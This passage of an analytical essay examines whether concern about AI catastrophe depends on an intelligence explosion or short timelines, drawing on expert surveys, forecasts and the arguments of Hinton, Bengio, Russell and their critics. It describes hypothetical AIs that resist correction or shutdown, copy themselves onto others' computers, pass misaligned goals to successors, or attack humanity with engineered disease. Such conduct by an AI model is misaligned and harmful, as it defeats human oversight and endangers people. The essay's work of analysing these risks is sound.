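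Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's AI to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual, with no single moment when self-improvement starts to work.

It is hard to tell from this which group is better informed. Company staff have watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have an incentive to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism. One PhD student told the interviewers that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in universities,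 seem unusual among academics in having signed a paper that treats an explosion as a real possibility.

Interviewees also discussed whether one project could pull ahead of the others. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable AI for their own use. The most common reason they gave was that selling it would help the companies' competitors.

The 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through their work on related subjects. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight from conference workshops, including one on AI that improves without human supervision. The other ten came through personal contacts, recommendations from earlier interviewees and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also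 funded the study. One author did the main analysis alone, using Anthropic's Claude to sort people's positions into categories, and nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

### Timelines given in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives more recent dates, from a panel that the institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. The panellists considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that anyone can buy, that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as human labour.

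The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would exist before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

These dates may be later than the ones panellists would give for AGI itself. The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might not happen until years after it arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that another question for this panel was poorly worded because even its slow-progress scenario included advances that nobody could take for granted, such as a general household robot.

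The panel has also underestimated short-term progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before they had all replied, METR put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. These mistakes are a reason to suspect that the experts' dates for AGI are too late, although those dates could still be right, because AGI has to cover every office job and not only programming.

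Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster whose company aims to automate all work, expects faster progress than the panel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that in November Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. The panel's answers imply about the same chance of AGI, which is less capable than the AI Erdil described, by 2039. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The first part of Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and his business partner was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

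Erdil was nevertheless the more sceptical debater in November. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario of a takeoff within a year, put the chance of the same explosion above 50 per cent. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that the world needed a workable plan whichever of them was right. Apart from speed, they also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people once AIs far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

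### Whether worried researchers expect faster progress

If concern depends on speed, the people who are most worried should tend to expect the fastest progress. Müller and Bostrom's four groups fit this pattern fairly well:

| Group | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of that | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended conferences on general AI | 2040 | 15 per cent | 24 per cent |
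| Attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 5 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 2050 | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |

The last column shows means and the other two show medians. The two most worried groups expected both a shorter timeline and a faster takeoff, so the table can't show which of these was related to their worry. It also can't show cause and effect. Expecting a fast takeoff may make people worry, but worried people may also read more arguments for a fast takeoff, and some conferences may attract people who are already worried and expect a fast takeoff.

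AI Impacts' surveys allow a rough test of whether concern depends on timelines. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. If concern depended heavily on the timeline, it should have risen, but the median chance given to AI causing human extinction or leaving humanity permanently powerless stayed at 5 per cent. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Respondents' views on takeoff hardly changed.

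This is only a rough test, because different people took part each year. The questions also set no deadline, so the answers measure how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was, not how urgently they wanted to prevent it. Urgency may depend more on timelines. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents said that the problem Russell describes, of machines with the wrong objective, was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, which is close to Hanson's view that such work can wait.

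The median chance of extinction was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI more because it already worries them. They also report that 71 per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second gave more than a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The 71 per cent figure can't be right if the first group's median answer to the same question was 5 per cent, as they report elsewhere, because at least half the group would then have answered 5 per cent or less.

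In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked more directly about timelines and concern. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42 per cent of respondents agreed that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 3.18 and AI safety researchers 1.86.

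The statement combines a forecast with a judgement about whether distant dangers matter, so agreement with it doesn't clearly show that long timelines make researchers less concerned. Russell would have rejected it in 2019, even though he thought superintelligence might be 80 years away. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everybody answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements. These respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause without being AGI.

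Field also asked when people *wanted* AGI to be built, and their answers correlated strongly with their concern. This is unsurprising, since people who fear AGI have good reason to want it delayed, and it doesn't show when they expected AGI to arrive. He did not ask about takeoff speed. The groups differed at least as much in their beliefs about control as in their responses to the statement about distance. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and academics averaged 2.93. However, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

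Field also ran a small experiment, which can reveal more about causes than a correlation can. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, which included Russell's argument about AI's objectives, a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a news article that did not mention AGI. If worry depended mainly on believing that AGI was close, Aschenbrenner's passage should have had the largest effect. No passage clearly changed people's opinions, and readers found Russell's slightly more convincing than the rest. But only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each passage, and few people change their minds about such a subject after five minutes of reading.

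A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute distinguishes expectations about speed from concern more clearly. The 2026 safety report cites this study for the chance of AI progress tripling in speed. The participants, eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, also estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or the world's energy use doubling in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent.

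The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap between them remained. For example, if a speedup doubled everyone's estimates, 18 per cent would become 36 and 0.5 per cent would become 1.

The exact figures mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, so their views may differ from those of AI researchers. Even so, both the experts and the superforecasters believed that faster progress would make extreme events more likely, and they still disagreed when they assumed the same speed. The experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and thought that physical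 limits and human intervention would probably prevent a disaster anyway.

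## Does the concern need a sudden jump, short timelines or neither?

Surveys can show whether worried researchers tend to expect fast progress, but not whether their reasons for worrying would still hold if progress were slow. One way to test this is to write those reasons as premises, remove one assumption about speed at a time, and see which premises no longer hold.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell put the case differently, but they share roughly this argument:

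1. People will build AI that is better than they are at the things that give people control over the world, such as planning, persuasion and science.
2. Some of this AI will pursue goals on its own.
3. When that happens, people still won't know how to make sure that its goals match what they want.
4. An AI with the wrong goals will resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
5. Nobody will be able to stop it, even with the help of other AIs.

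Each premise is uncertain, so the argument supports the claim that the risk is serious, not a prediction that it will happen. It doesn't specify a date or a takeoff speed. But the premises about alignment and stopping a rogue AI concern what people will have managed to do by a certain point, which depends on how long they have.

### If there is no explosion

If AI reached human level in five years and then kept improving at today's pace, it could still surpass people, because computers can copy and share what they learn. It could also pursue goals and resist correction, since neither depends on how fast it improves.

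Without an explosion, the premise about alignment loses some of its support. An explosion would leave almost no time to study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. If there isn't one, researchers could study several generations of near-human AI and use each one to help align the next, as MacAskill proposes. Anyone who still expects them to fail needs another reason. Russell argues that a capable machine may hide its faults. Writing in July 2024, Bengio points to the race between companies and adds that when future risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

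Gradual progress also makes it harder to rely on AI to solve alignment in time. Some people expect the first AI that matches expert researchers to do this before powerful AI is widely used. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that AI won't reach that level at a single moment, so there will be no clear gap between having AI that can do the research and having powerful agents working everywhere.

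The premise that nobody could stop a rogue AI is the hardest to defend without an intelligence explosion. A system that improved enormously in a week would have no equals, but if progress is steady, a rogue AI would face many others almost as capable, most of them belonging to people who don't want a catastrophe.

### Whether well-behaved AIs could stop a rogue one

In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio raised the objection that safe AIs could counter a rogue one. He agreed that a large and varied set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help, but said he was most concerned about a sudden jump, which would produce an AI with no equals. Although his main argument that year didn't mention a jump, his answer to this objection depended on one.

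By July 2024 he had an answer that didn't need one. He wrote that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and that a rogue AI could choose a weapon that favours the attacker. His main example was biological weapons. An attacker can develop a disease in secret and release it all at once, while defenders can start looking for a cure only afterwards. Armies rarely use such weapons because the disease may spread to their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI whose goal was to eliminate humanity.

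A made-up example shows why defensive AI might not be enough. Suppose 100 people catch an engineered disease on the same day and cases double every four days. If scientists need 30 days to design a vaccine and 60 more to manufacture and distribute it, about 590 million people will have caught the disease by then. If AI cuts the design time to one day, the number falls to about 4 million. The AI has prevented more than 99 per cent of the infections, but it can't do much to shorten the 60 days of manufacturing and distribution, and such delays matter more as attacks get faster.

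Defenders have done better in computing. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists sceptical of drastic measures against AI, describe this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For years, automated tools that anybody can download have found software flaws far faster than unaided people. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they have better access to the systems they are testing. But there was a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and a rogue AI might need only one such period.

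Kapoor and Narayanan are also less worried about biological weapons than Bengio is. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would work against people and AIs alike, and governments could introduce them now.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of getting past the defences, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attacks would be about 63 per cent. In practice, defenders would learn from early failed attacks, so the figure should be lower.

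An AI could attack successfully and still fail to take control. If it killed most people, it would lose the workers who run its power stations and repair its computers, unless robots could replace them. Bengio mentions such robots in 2024, when he describes self-preserving AIs that no longer need humans. Without a sudden jump, his argument therefore depends on attack being easier than defence in at least one field, and on the attacker being able to survive its own attack.

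The first of these requirements is much disputed. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees with him that this balance is central to whether people could defend themselves against a misaligned AI.

There are other ways to defend the premise. If alignment is hard enough, there may be no well-behaved AIs to help, because an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AI will behave well. Millions of AIs might also be copies of a few models with the same faults, so their number would offer little protection. Or careful companies might hold back from building very powerful AI while a reckless one went ahead. Bengio warned in May 2023 that knowing how to build safe superintelligent AI would not prevent somebody from building a dangerous one.

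### If human-level AI is decades away

If human-level AI is 60 years away but an intelligence explosion follows within months of it, a rogue AI would again have no equals, so the premise that nobody could stop it is just as strong. The premise about alignment is weaker, because researchers would have had 60 years to work on the problem.

A longer timeline affects how urgent the risk is more than whether it is real. A risk is real if the harm has a substantial chance of happening unless people prevent it, and urgent if waiting would make the harm harder to prevent. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2090 can consistently think that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and that nobody needs to work on the problem before 2050.

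Anyone who thinks a distant danger is urgent has to believe that solving it will take a long time and that people can usefully start now. Russell believes both, but Hanson doubts that people can usefully start now, because he thinks nobody can design safety measures for machines whose design is still unknown.

Bengio replies to this kind of objection in his FAQ, at least for laws and institutions. He points out that people proposed ways to control atomic power in the 1910s, decades before the first reactor, and that rules on biological agents don't depend on knowing the exact germ. Without knowing how powerful AI will work, governments could likewise require companies to report on it, get licences for it and let outsiders audit it.

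### How a short timeline can do the work of an explosion

An explosion and a short timeline can both leave people with too little time to solve alignment. Which one matters more depends on what kind of research would solve it. Suppose that the solution needs either 30 years of research of any kind, or 5 years of research on AI that has already reached human level:

| Time until human-level AI | Length of takeoff | Time until superintelligence | Enough time if any research counts (30 years)? | Enough time if only research on human-level AI counts (5 years)? |
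|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 months | 5½ years | No | No |
| 5 years | 15 years | 20 years | No | Yes |
| 40 years | 6 months | 40½ years | Yes | No |
| 40 years | 15 years | 55 years | Yes | Yes |

In this example, if any research counts, the short timeline is enough to cause failure, with or without the explosion. If only research on human-level AI counts, the explosion is enough, however long the timeline is. Hanson's view that early research is mostly wasted therefore makes takeoff speed more important, although he doesn't expect one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

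Institutions are more like the first case. Laws and treaties take years, and most of that time is spent on negotiation, which can begin long before human-level AI exists. Someone who expects human-level AI in five years can therefore worry about unprepared governments without expecting an explosion.

A short timeline makes a rogue AI harder to stop, but by less than an intelligence explosion would. An explosion might give one AI a lead over the others, while a short timeline only makes it more likely that the AI will appear before hospitals, power companies and governments have improved their defences.

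### The case that concern needs rapid growth

The argument for concern is weakest if AI advances slowly and human-level AI is far away. The strongest objection in that case combines arguments about how capable AI can become and how quickly people will give it power.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the first. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down instead:

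- Good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so companies had to spend vastly more to keep up the pace.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, much as the human share of the work limits how far AI can speed up research.
- Physical limits eventually bind. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom.
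- Ability rises more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains.

Thorstad also warns against extending a steep curve into the future. In 1960, three researchers fitted one to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth slowed decades ago, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion.

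In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument, the explosion explains why people would be almost powerless against a superintelligent AI. The rest of the argument holds that such an AI could have almost any goal, and that most goals would lead it to seek power. Thorstad argues that without an explosion, we lose the original reason to think that an AI with bad goals would threaten humanity's existence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform society over decades, however fast its abilities improve in the laboratory, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from how people use it. Companies first have to turn a new model into products, and then people have to change how they work.

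Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained very little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and hired workers. Many people who use AI may also use it only lightly. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

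Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competition made American garment factories, mines and steamboats dangerous until regulators penalized owners for poor safety. If Thorstad is right, people won't soon face an AI far more capable than they are. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a very capable AI will gain power only as fast as people hand it over. Together, these arguments cast doubt on the premises that people won't solve alignment in time and that they couldn't stop a rogue AI.

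Some worries about AI depend on rapid progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress compressed into a few years. Governments would have to decide in quick succession about new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. If the same inventions arrived over a hundred years, governments could deal with many of them one at a time.

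### Replies that don't need an explosion

Thorstad's argument is much stronger against an explosion than against superhuman AI. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He calculates that if its intelligence then doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he doesn't think is fast enough to be an explosion. But people who are now 40 could easily live through those 20 years. His point about diminishing returns counts against a thousandfold rise at any speed. The academics' argument doesn't depend on a rise that large, though, because an AI only somewhat better than the best people could still be dangerous if a million copies of it were running.

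Thorstad lists Russell's *Human Compatible* among the defences of an intelligence explosion. Russell treats an explosion as possible, but his argument about wrong objectives doesn't depend on one. Thorstad says his paper allays fears of AI only "insofar as those fears are driven by the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument".

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies only to dangers that depend on people adopting AI. They accept this for deliberate misuse, since a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted it. An AI that copies itself onto other people's computers doesn't need those people to have adopted it either. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own systems, so they could lose control of one long before most of the economy had reorganised around AI.

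For these cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control rather than slowness. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely but think people can stop capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers could give each system access only to what it needs, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading in a stock market crash. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement about control would remain even if adoption took fifty years.

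Slow institutions delay laws about AI as well as its spread. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even if AI advances explosively inside the laboratories, it could take far longer to transform daily life. It also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior Google technologist, as saying that democracies, economies and legal systems were not built to absorb AI at its present rate of advance.

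### Losing influence without a jump

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes such a transformation, in which people lose control without an intelligence explosion or any AI seizing power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on people will tend to lose out to those that don't. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies can ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. The companies can then use their wealth to influence the law, which makes it harder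 for citizens to reverse the change.

Kulveit and his co-authors think humans could permanently lose their influence, and possibly go extinct, through a series of steps, none of which has to look like a disaster. For example, a bank lets AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry lets AI draft its regulations because it is quicker. They think this outcome is possible even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

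Slow adoption doesn't prevent this, because adoption is how it happens. But it gives people decades to notice and object while most of them still have votes and jobs. The argument therefore holds only if competition between companies and countries is strong enough to override those objections for a very long time. The slow response to climate change shows that this is possible, but people have reversed other harmful trends once they could see them.

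Kulveit and his co-authors reach a conclusion similar to the academics', but by a different argument. This argument depends on people no longer being useful, not on AI having the wrong goals or resisting correction.

Narayanan shares part of this worry. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that a future in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned. He thinks people can prevent it through policy and politics, though he expects that to be hard. He also said that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Even then, he doesn't think a self-improving system would automatically be humanlike, transform the economy or become superintelligent. A new medicine, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which often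 take 10 to 15 years.

### Testing the answer on people

Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when their timelines shortened, which suggests that short timelines mattered to them. Bengio comes close to confirming this in his FAQ, where a sceptic says it is a waste of time to guard against superhuman AI before anyone knows what it will look like. Bengio replies that he "used to think exactly like this" because he thought such AI was still far away, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind.

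In early 2023, Hinton shortened his timeline and also came to suspect that digital systems had an advantage over brains, which would make AI more dangerous whenever it arrived. Bengio writes that the new models gave researchers good clues about what AI could already do and what it still lacked, which answers part of the sceptic's objection without referring to dates. A shorter timeline seems to have made both men take the argument seriously, but that doesn't mean they would abandon it if progress stalled.

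Russell shows that a person can be very concerned without having a short timeline. LeCun shared Hinton's and Bengio's timeline in 2023 but not their alarm, so a short timeline doesn't always lead to alarm. Narayanan even agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy once people have spent a couple of decades adapting to them. LeCun and Narayanan differ from the others mostly in their confidence that people will stay in control.

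Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a longer timeline and doubts that there will be an explosion. He isn't an independent researcher in the sense used here, because he helped to found effective altruism, but his views show what concern can remain when someone expects slower progress. He argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and he thinks AI may lack the judgement to choose research problems and invent new approaches. In July 2026 he said that an explosion was credible but probably wouldn't happen.

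Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80 per cent confidence interval runs from about three years from now to more than a hundred. He compares governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start on earthworks that take years to finish.

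He nevertheless wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because a pause implies that work will restart automatically, while somebody would have to make the case for lifting a moratorium. One of his reasons doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, and he doesn't think a few companies have the right to impose that risk on everybody else.

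His other reasons involve speed, but not an explosion. If AI made five years of progress in one, the world might miss the smaller accidents that usually lead to safety rules, and the leading company might get years ahead of its rivals. AI might also speed up capabilities work more than safety work, and a misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its goals.

So Ord still makes some assumptions about speed, and he gives some weight to transformative AI arriving within months. But he thinks slower progress would make his remedy more achievable. He argues that the United States and China would be more likely to agree not to build superintelligence if their leaders could see the danger in systems that already existed.

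## What the comparison does to the claim of independent convergence

When people say that independent scientists converged on the early rationalists' view of AI, they may mean that both groups think AI could be catastrophic, that both expect it to advance at the same speed, or that each group reached its view without relying on the other. Any one could be true without the others. The September 2026 paper on automated AI research, which Hinton and Bengio signed, mainly affects the claim about speed.

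| Claim | Before 2026 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups think AI could be catastrophic | True since 2023 | Still true |
| Both groups agree on how fast AI would advance | False, because the scientists had no shared estimate | Partly true, because Hinton and Bengio now accept that an explosion could happen |
| The scientists reached their views separately | Mostly true of the danger, although Bengio learned from Russell and Hinton | Unchanged for the danger, but doubtful for speed |

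### What they agree on, and since when

Agreement about the danger was public by May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, names Hinton and Bengio as the lead signatories.

There was no such agreement about speed. Bengio wrote in 2024 that a takeoff might last months, Russell treated an intelligence explosion as possible, and Hinton said almost nothing about it. Commentators sometimes inferred views about speed from timelines. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, treats Hinton's and Bengio's five-year forecasts as a sign that talk of an imminent explosion has spread beyond AI companies. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off.

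Since September, Hinton and Bengio have publicly agreed with Tom Davidson and other researchers who study takeoff that an intelligence explosion could happen. Russell did not sign the paper, perhaps because he disagreed with it, was not asked or was busy.

Their position is also quite different from the early rationalist one. In 2008 Yudkowsky meant a takeoff in weeks or hours, whereas in the paper's main calculation progress becomes ten times as fast over about 17 months. That is closer to what Davidson and MacAskill expect. Hinton and Bengio have therefore moved towards the view of a later generation of researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, who had already moved away from expecting a takeoff in days.

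### What the scientists had already read

Bengio heard the arguments for AI risk long before they worried him. In their autumn 2023 interview, he told Lovely that he first encountered the idea about a decade earlier, and that other communities had been discussing it for at least 15 years before that. He had supervised David Krueger's master's degree, and Krueger, who later co-wrote the Science paper, was already very concerned about it. Bengio paid little attention because he thought dangerous AI was far away and that AI would bring many benefits first.

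In 2019 he read Russell's *Human Compatible*. Until then, he said, he might have said that people would simply build AI to do what they wanted. The book made him see that this would be hard. When ChatGPT led him to shorten his timeline in early 2023, he put the two thoughts together, "like, one plus one equals two": nobody knew how to make such AI safe, and it might arrive within five years.

Bengio also gave a more personal reason in his April 2025 talk. He said he had read several books and talked to people about AI safety but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about how his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

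Bengio's concern is only partly independent of Russell's and Hinton's. If reading about the danger had been enough to persuade him, he would have changed his mind in 2013 or 2019. But he learned from Russell why machines with goals are hard to control, and he credits Hinton with the argument that digital systems can share what they learn. Counting the three as independent witnesses therefore counts some of the same reasoning twice.

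Russell dates his change of mind to a sabbatical between 2012 and 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so it can't explain how Russell's worry began, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both written about the subject before then. On speed, *Human Compatible* uses an older theory, the intelligence explosion that Good proposed in 1965. But Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective doesn't depend on that theory, and Bengio says he took this argument from the book.

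Hinton's main argument also resembles one Yudkowsky suggested in 2013, that AIs able to copy skills directly to one another would accumulate knowledge far better than people can. But this follows from the way computers store information, and Hinton, who had spent his career comparing artificial networks with brains, could easily have noticed it on his own. Similarity between two arguments is weak evidence of borrowing unless they also share an unusual assumption or mistake.

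### Who wrote the 2026 paper

Seven of the paper's 22 authors had also signed the 2024 Science paper: Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song, Philip Torr, Sheila McIlraith, Jeff Clune and Sören Mindermann. Mindermann, a machine-learning researcher, connects several of the documents that people cite as separate signs of agreement. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Sören Mindermann*, describes him as the scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, on which he worked with Bengio. He had previously worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (now GovAI). His name comes last in the author lists of the Science paper, the 2026 safety report and the 2026 explosion paper, a position research teams often give to whoever supervised the work.

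Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry also helped to write the 2026 safety report before they co-wrote the explosion paper. So did Anson Ho, whose estimates of r, the returns to research effort, provide the figures for its 17-month calculation. Where the three documents agree about automated AI research, it is partly because some of the same people wrote them.

The paper by Chan and colleagues draws on the tradition that Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped to build, although it cites neither of them and credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and to Alan Turing, who discussed it in 1951. It takes its central concept, an explosion driven by software alone, from an analysis that Davidson and Daniel Eth published in 2025. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, calls this software feedback loop the "classic" scenario. The loop's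 r plays much the same role as k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison. Chan and colleagues also refer readers to *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander and others.

The evidence about speed comes from a small circle of researchers, several of whom wrote the paper or commented on it:

| Question | Main source | Connection to the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Do ideas get harder to find too quickly? | Ho and Whitfill | Ho gave feedback |
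| Would computing power run short? | Whitfill and Wu | Wu gave feedback |
| Could tasks that AI can't do prevent an explosion? | Davidson, Korinek and two other economists | Davidson and Korinek are co-authors |
| How close is the loop to sustaining itself? | Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu | Cunningham and Wu gave feedback |

Whitfill co-wrote three of these four sources. The estimates could still be right. Few people study the question, so those who do are bound to know one another, and some of their results count against an explosion. The equation comes from mainstream economics. But the 22 signatures don't represent 22 separate estimates of r. If Ho and Whitfill made a mistake when they used published papers to measure research effort, the mistake carries over into the 17-month figure, no matter how eminent the signatories are.

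The signatures also don't show who did what. Hinton may have checked every step of the calculation, or he may have agreed with the general warning and trusted his co-authors with the growth model. Large scientific teams often divide their work this way.

### Who paid for the research

Effective-altruist donors have supported both Russell and Bengio. In August 2016, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that this grant would be the centre's main source of money. Open Philanthropy later renewed it with another $11,955,246 over five years, bringing the total to about $17.5 million. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, dates the renewal to January 2021 in *UC Berkeley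 — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops his "Scientist AI", in June 2025. LawZero (2025) listed its early donors as the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research. It later received a grant from the Gates Foundation, which LawZero said brought its total funding to more than $35 million.

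Much larger commitments have since come from elsewhere. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the two countries signed a declaration in February 2026 naming LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. LawZero now lists a commitment of up to $300 million from the two governments, along with support from the chip maker NVIDIA. If the governments pay close to the full amount, effective-altruist donors will have supplied only a small part of LawZero's budget.

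The dates are evidence against the idea that donors bought these scientists' opinions. Russell had been warning the public for two years before his centre received its first grant, and Bengio for two years before he founded LawZero. Both scientists could also have had careers without the money.

Funding can still make agreement look more widespread than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 eminent scientists are worried about AI, and donors set up institutes for ten of them. Those ten can hire staff, train students and publish more, so the public will hear far more from worried scientists, although there are still only 20. Grants can also influence which ideas a scientist comes across later, because the new staff and students often come from the communities that care most about the subject. The funding therefore gives more reason to doubt that later agreement about speed is independent than to doubt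 that Russell and Bengio became worried for their own reasons.

### Borrowed theory or new evidence

One explanation of the 2026 agreement is that outsiders absorbed an existing theory. Writers in or near the rationalist and effective-altruist movements had spent almost two decades working out how an intelligence explosion might happen. When Hinton and Bengio came to write about speed, they could draw on those writers' concepts, models and estimates, and on co-authors who knew how to use them.

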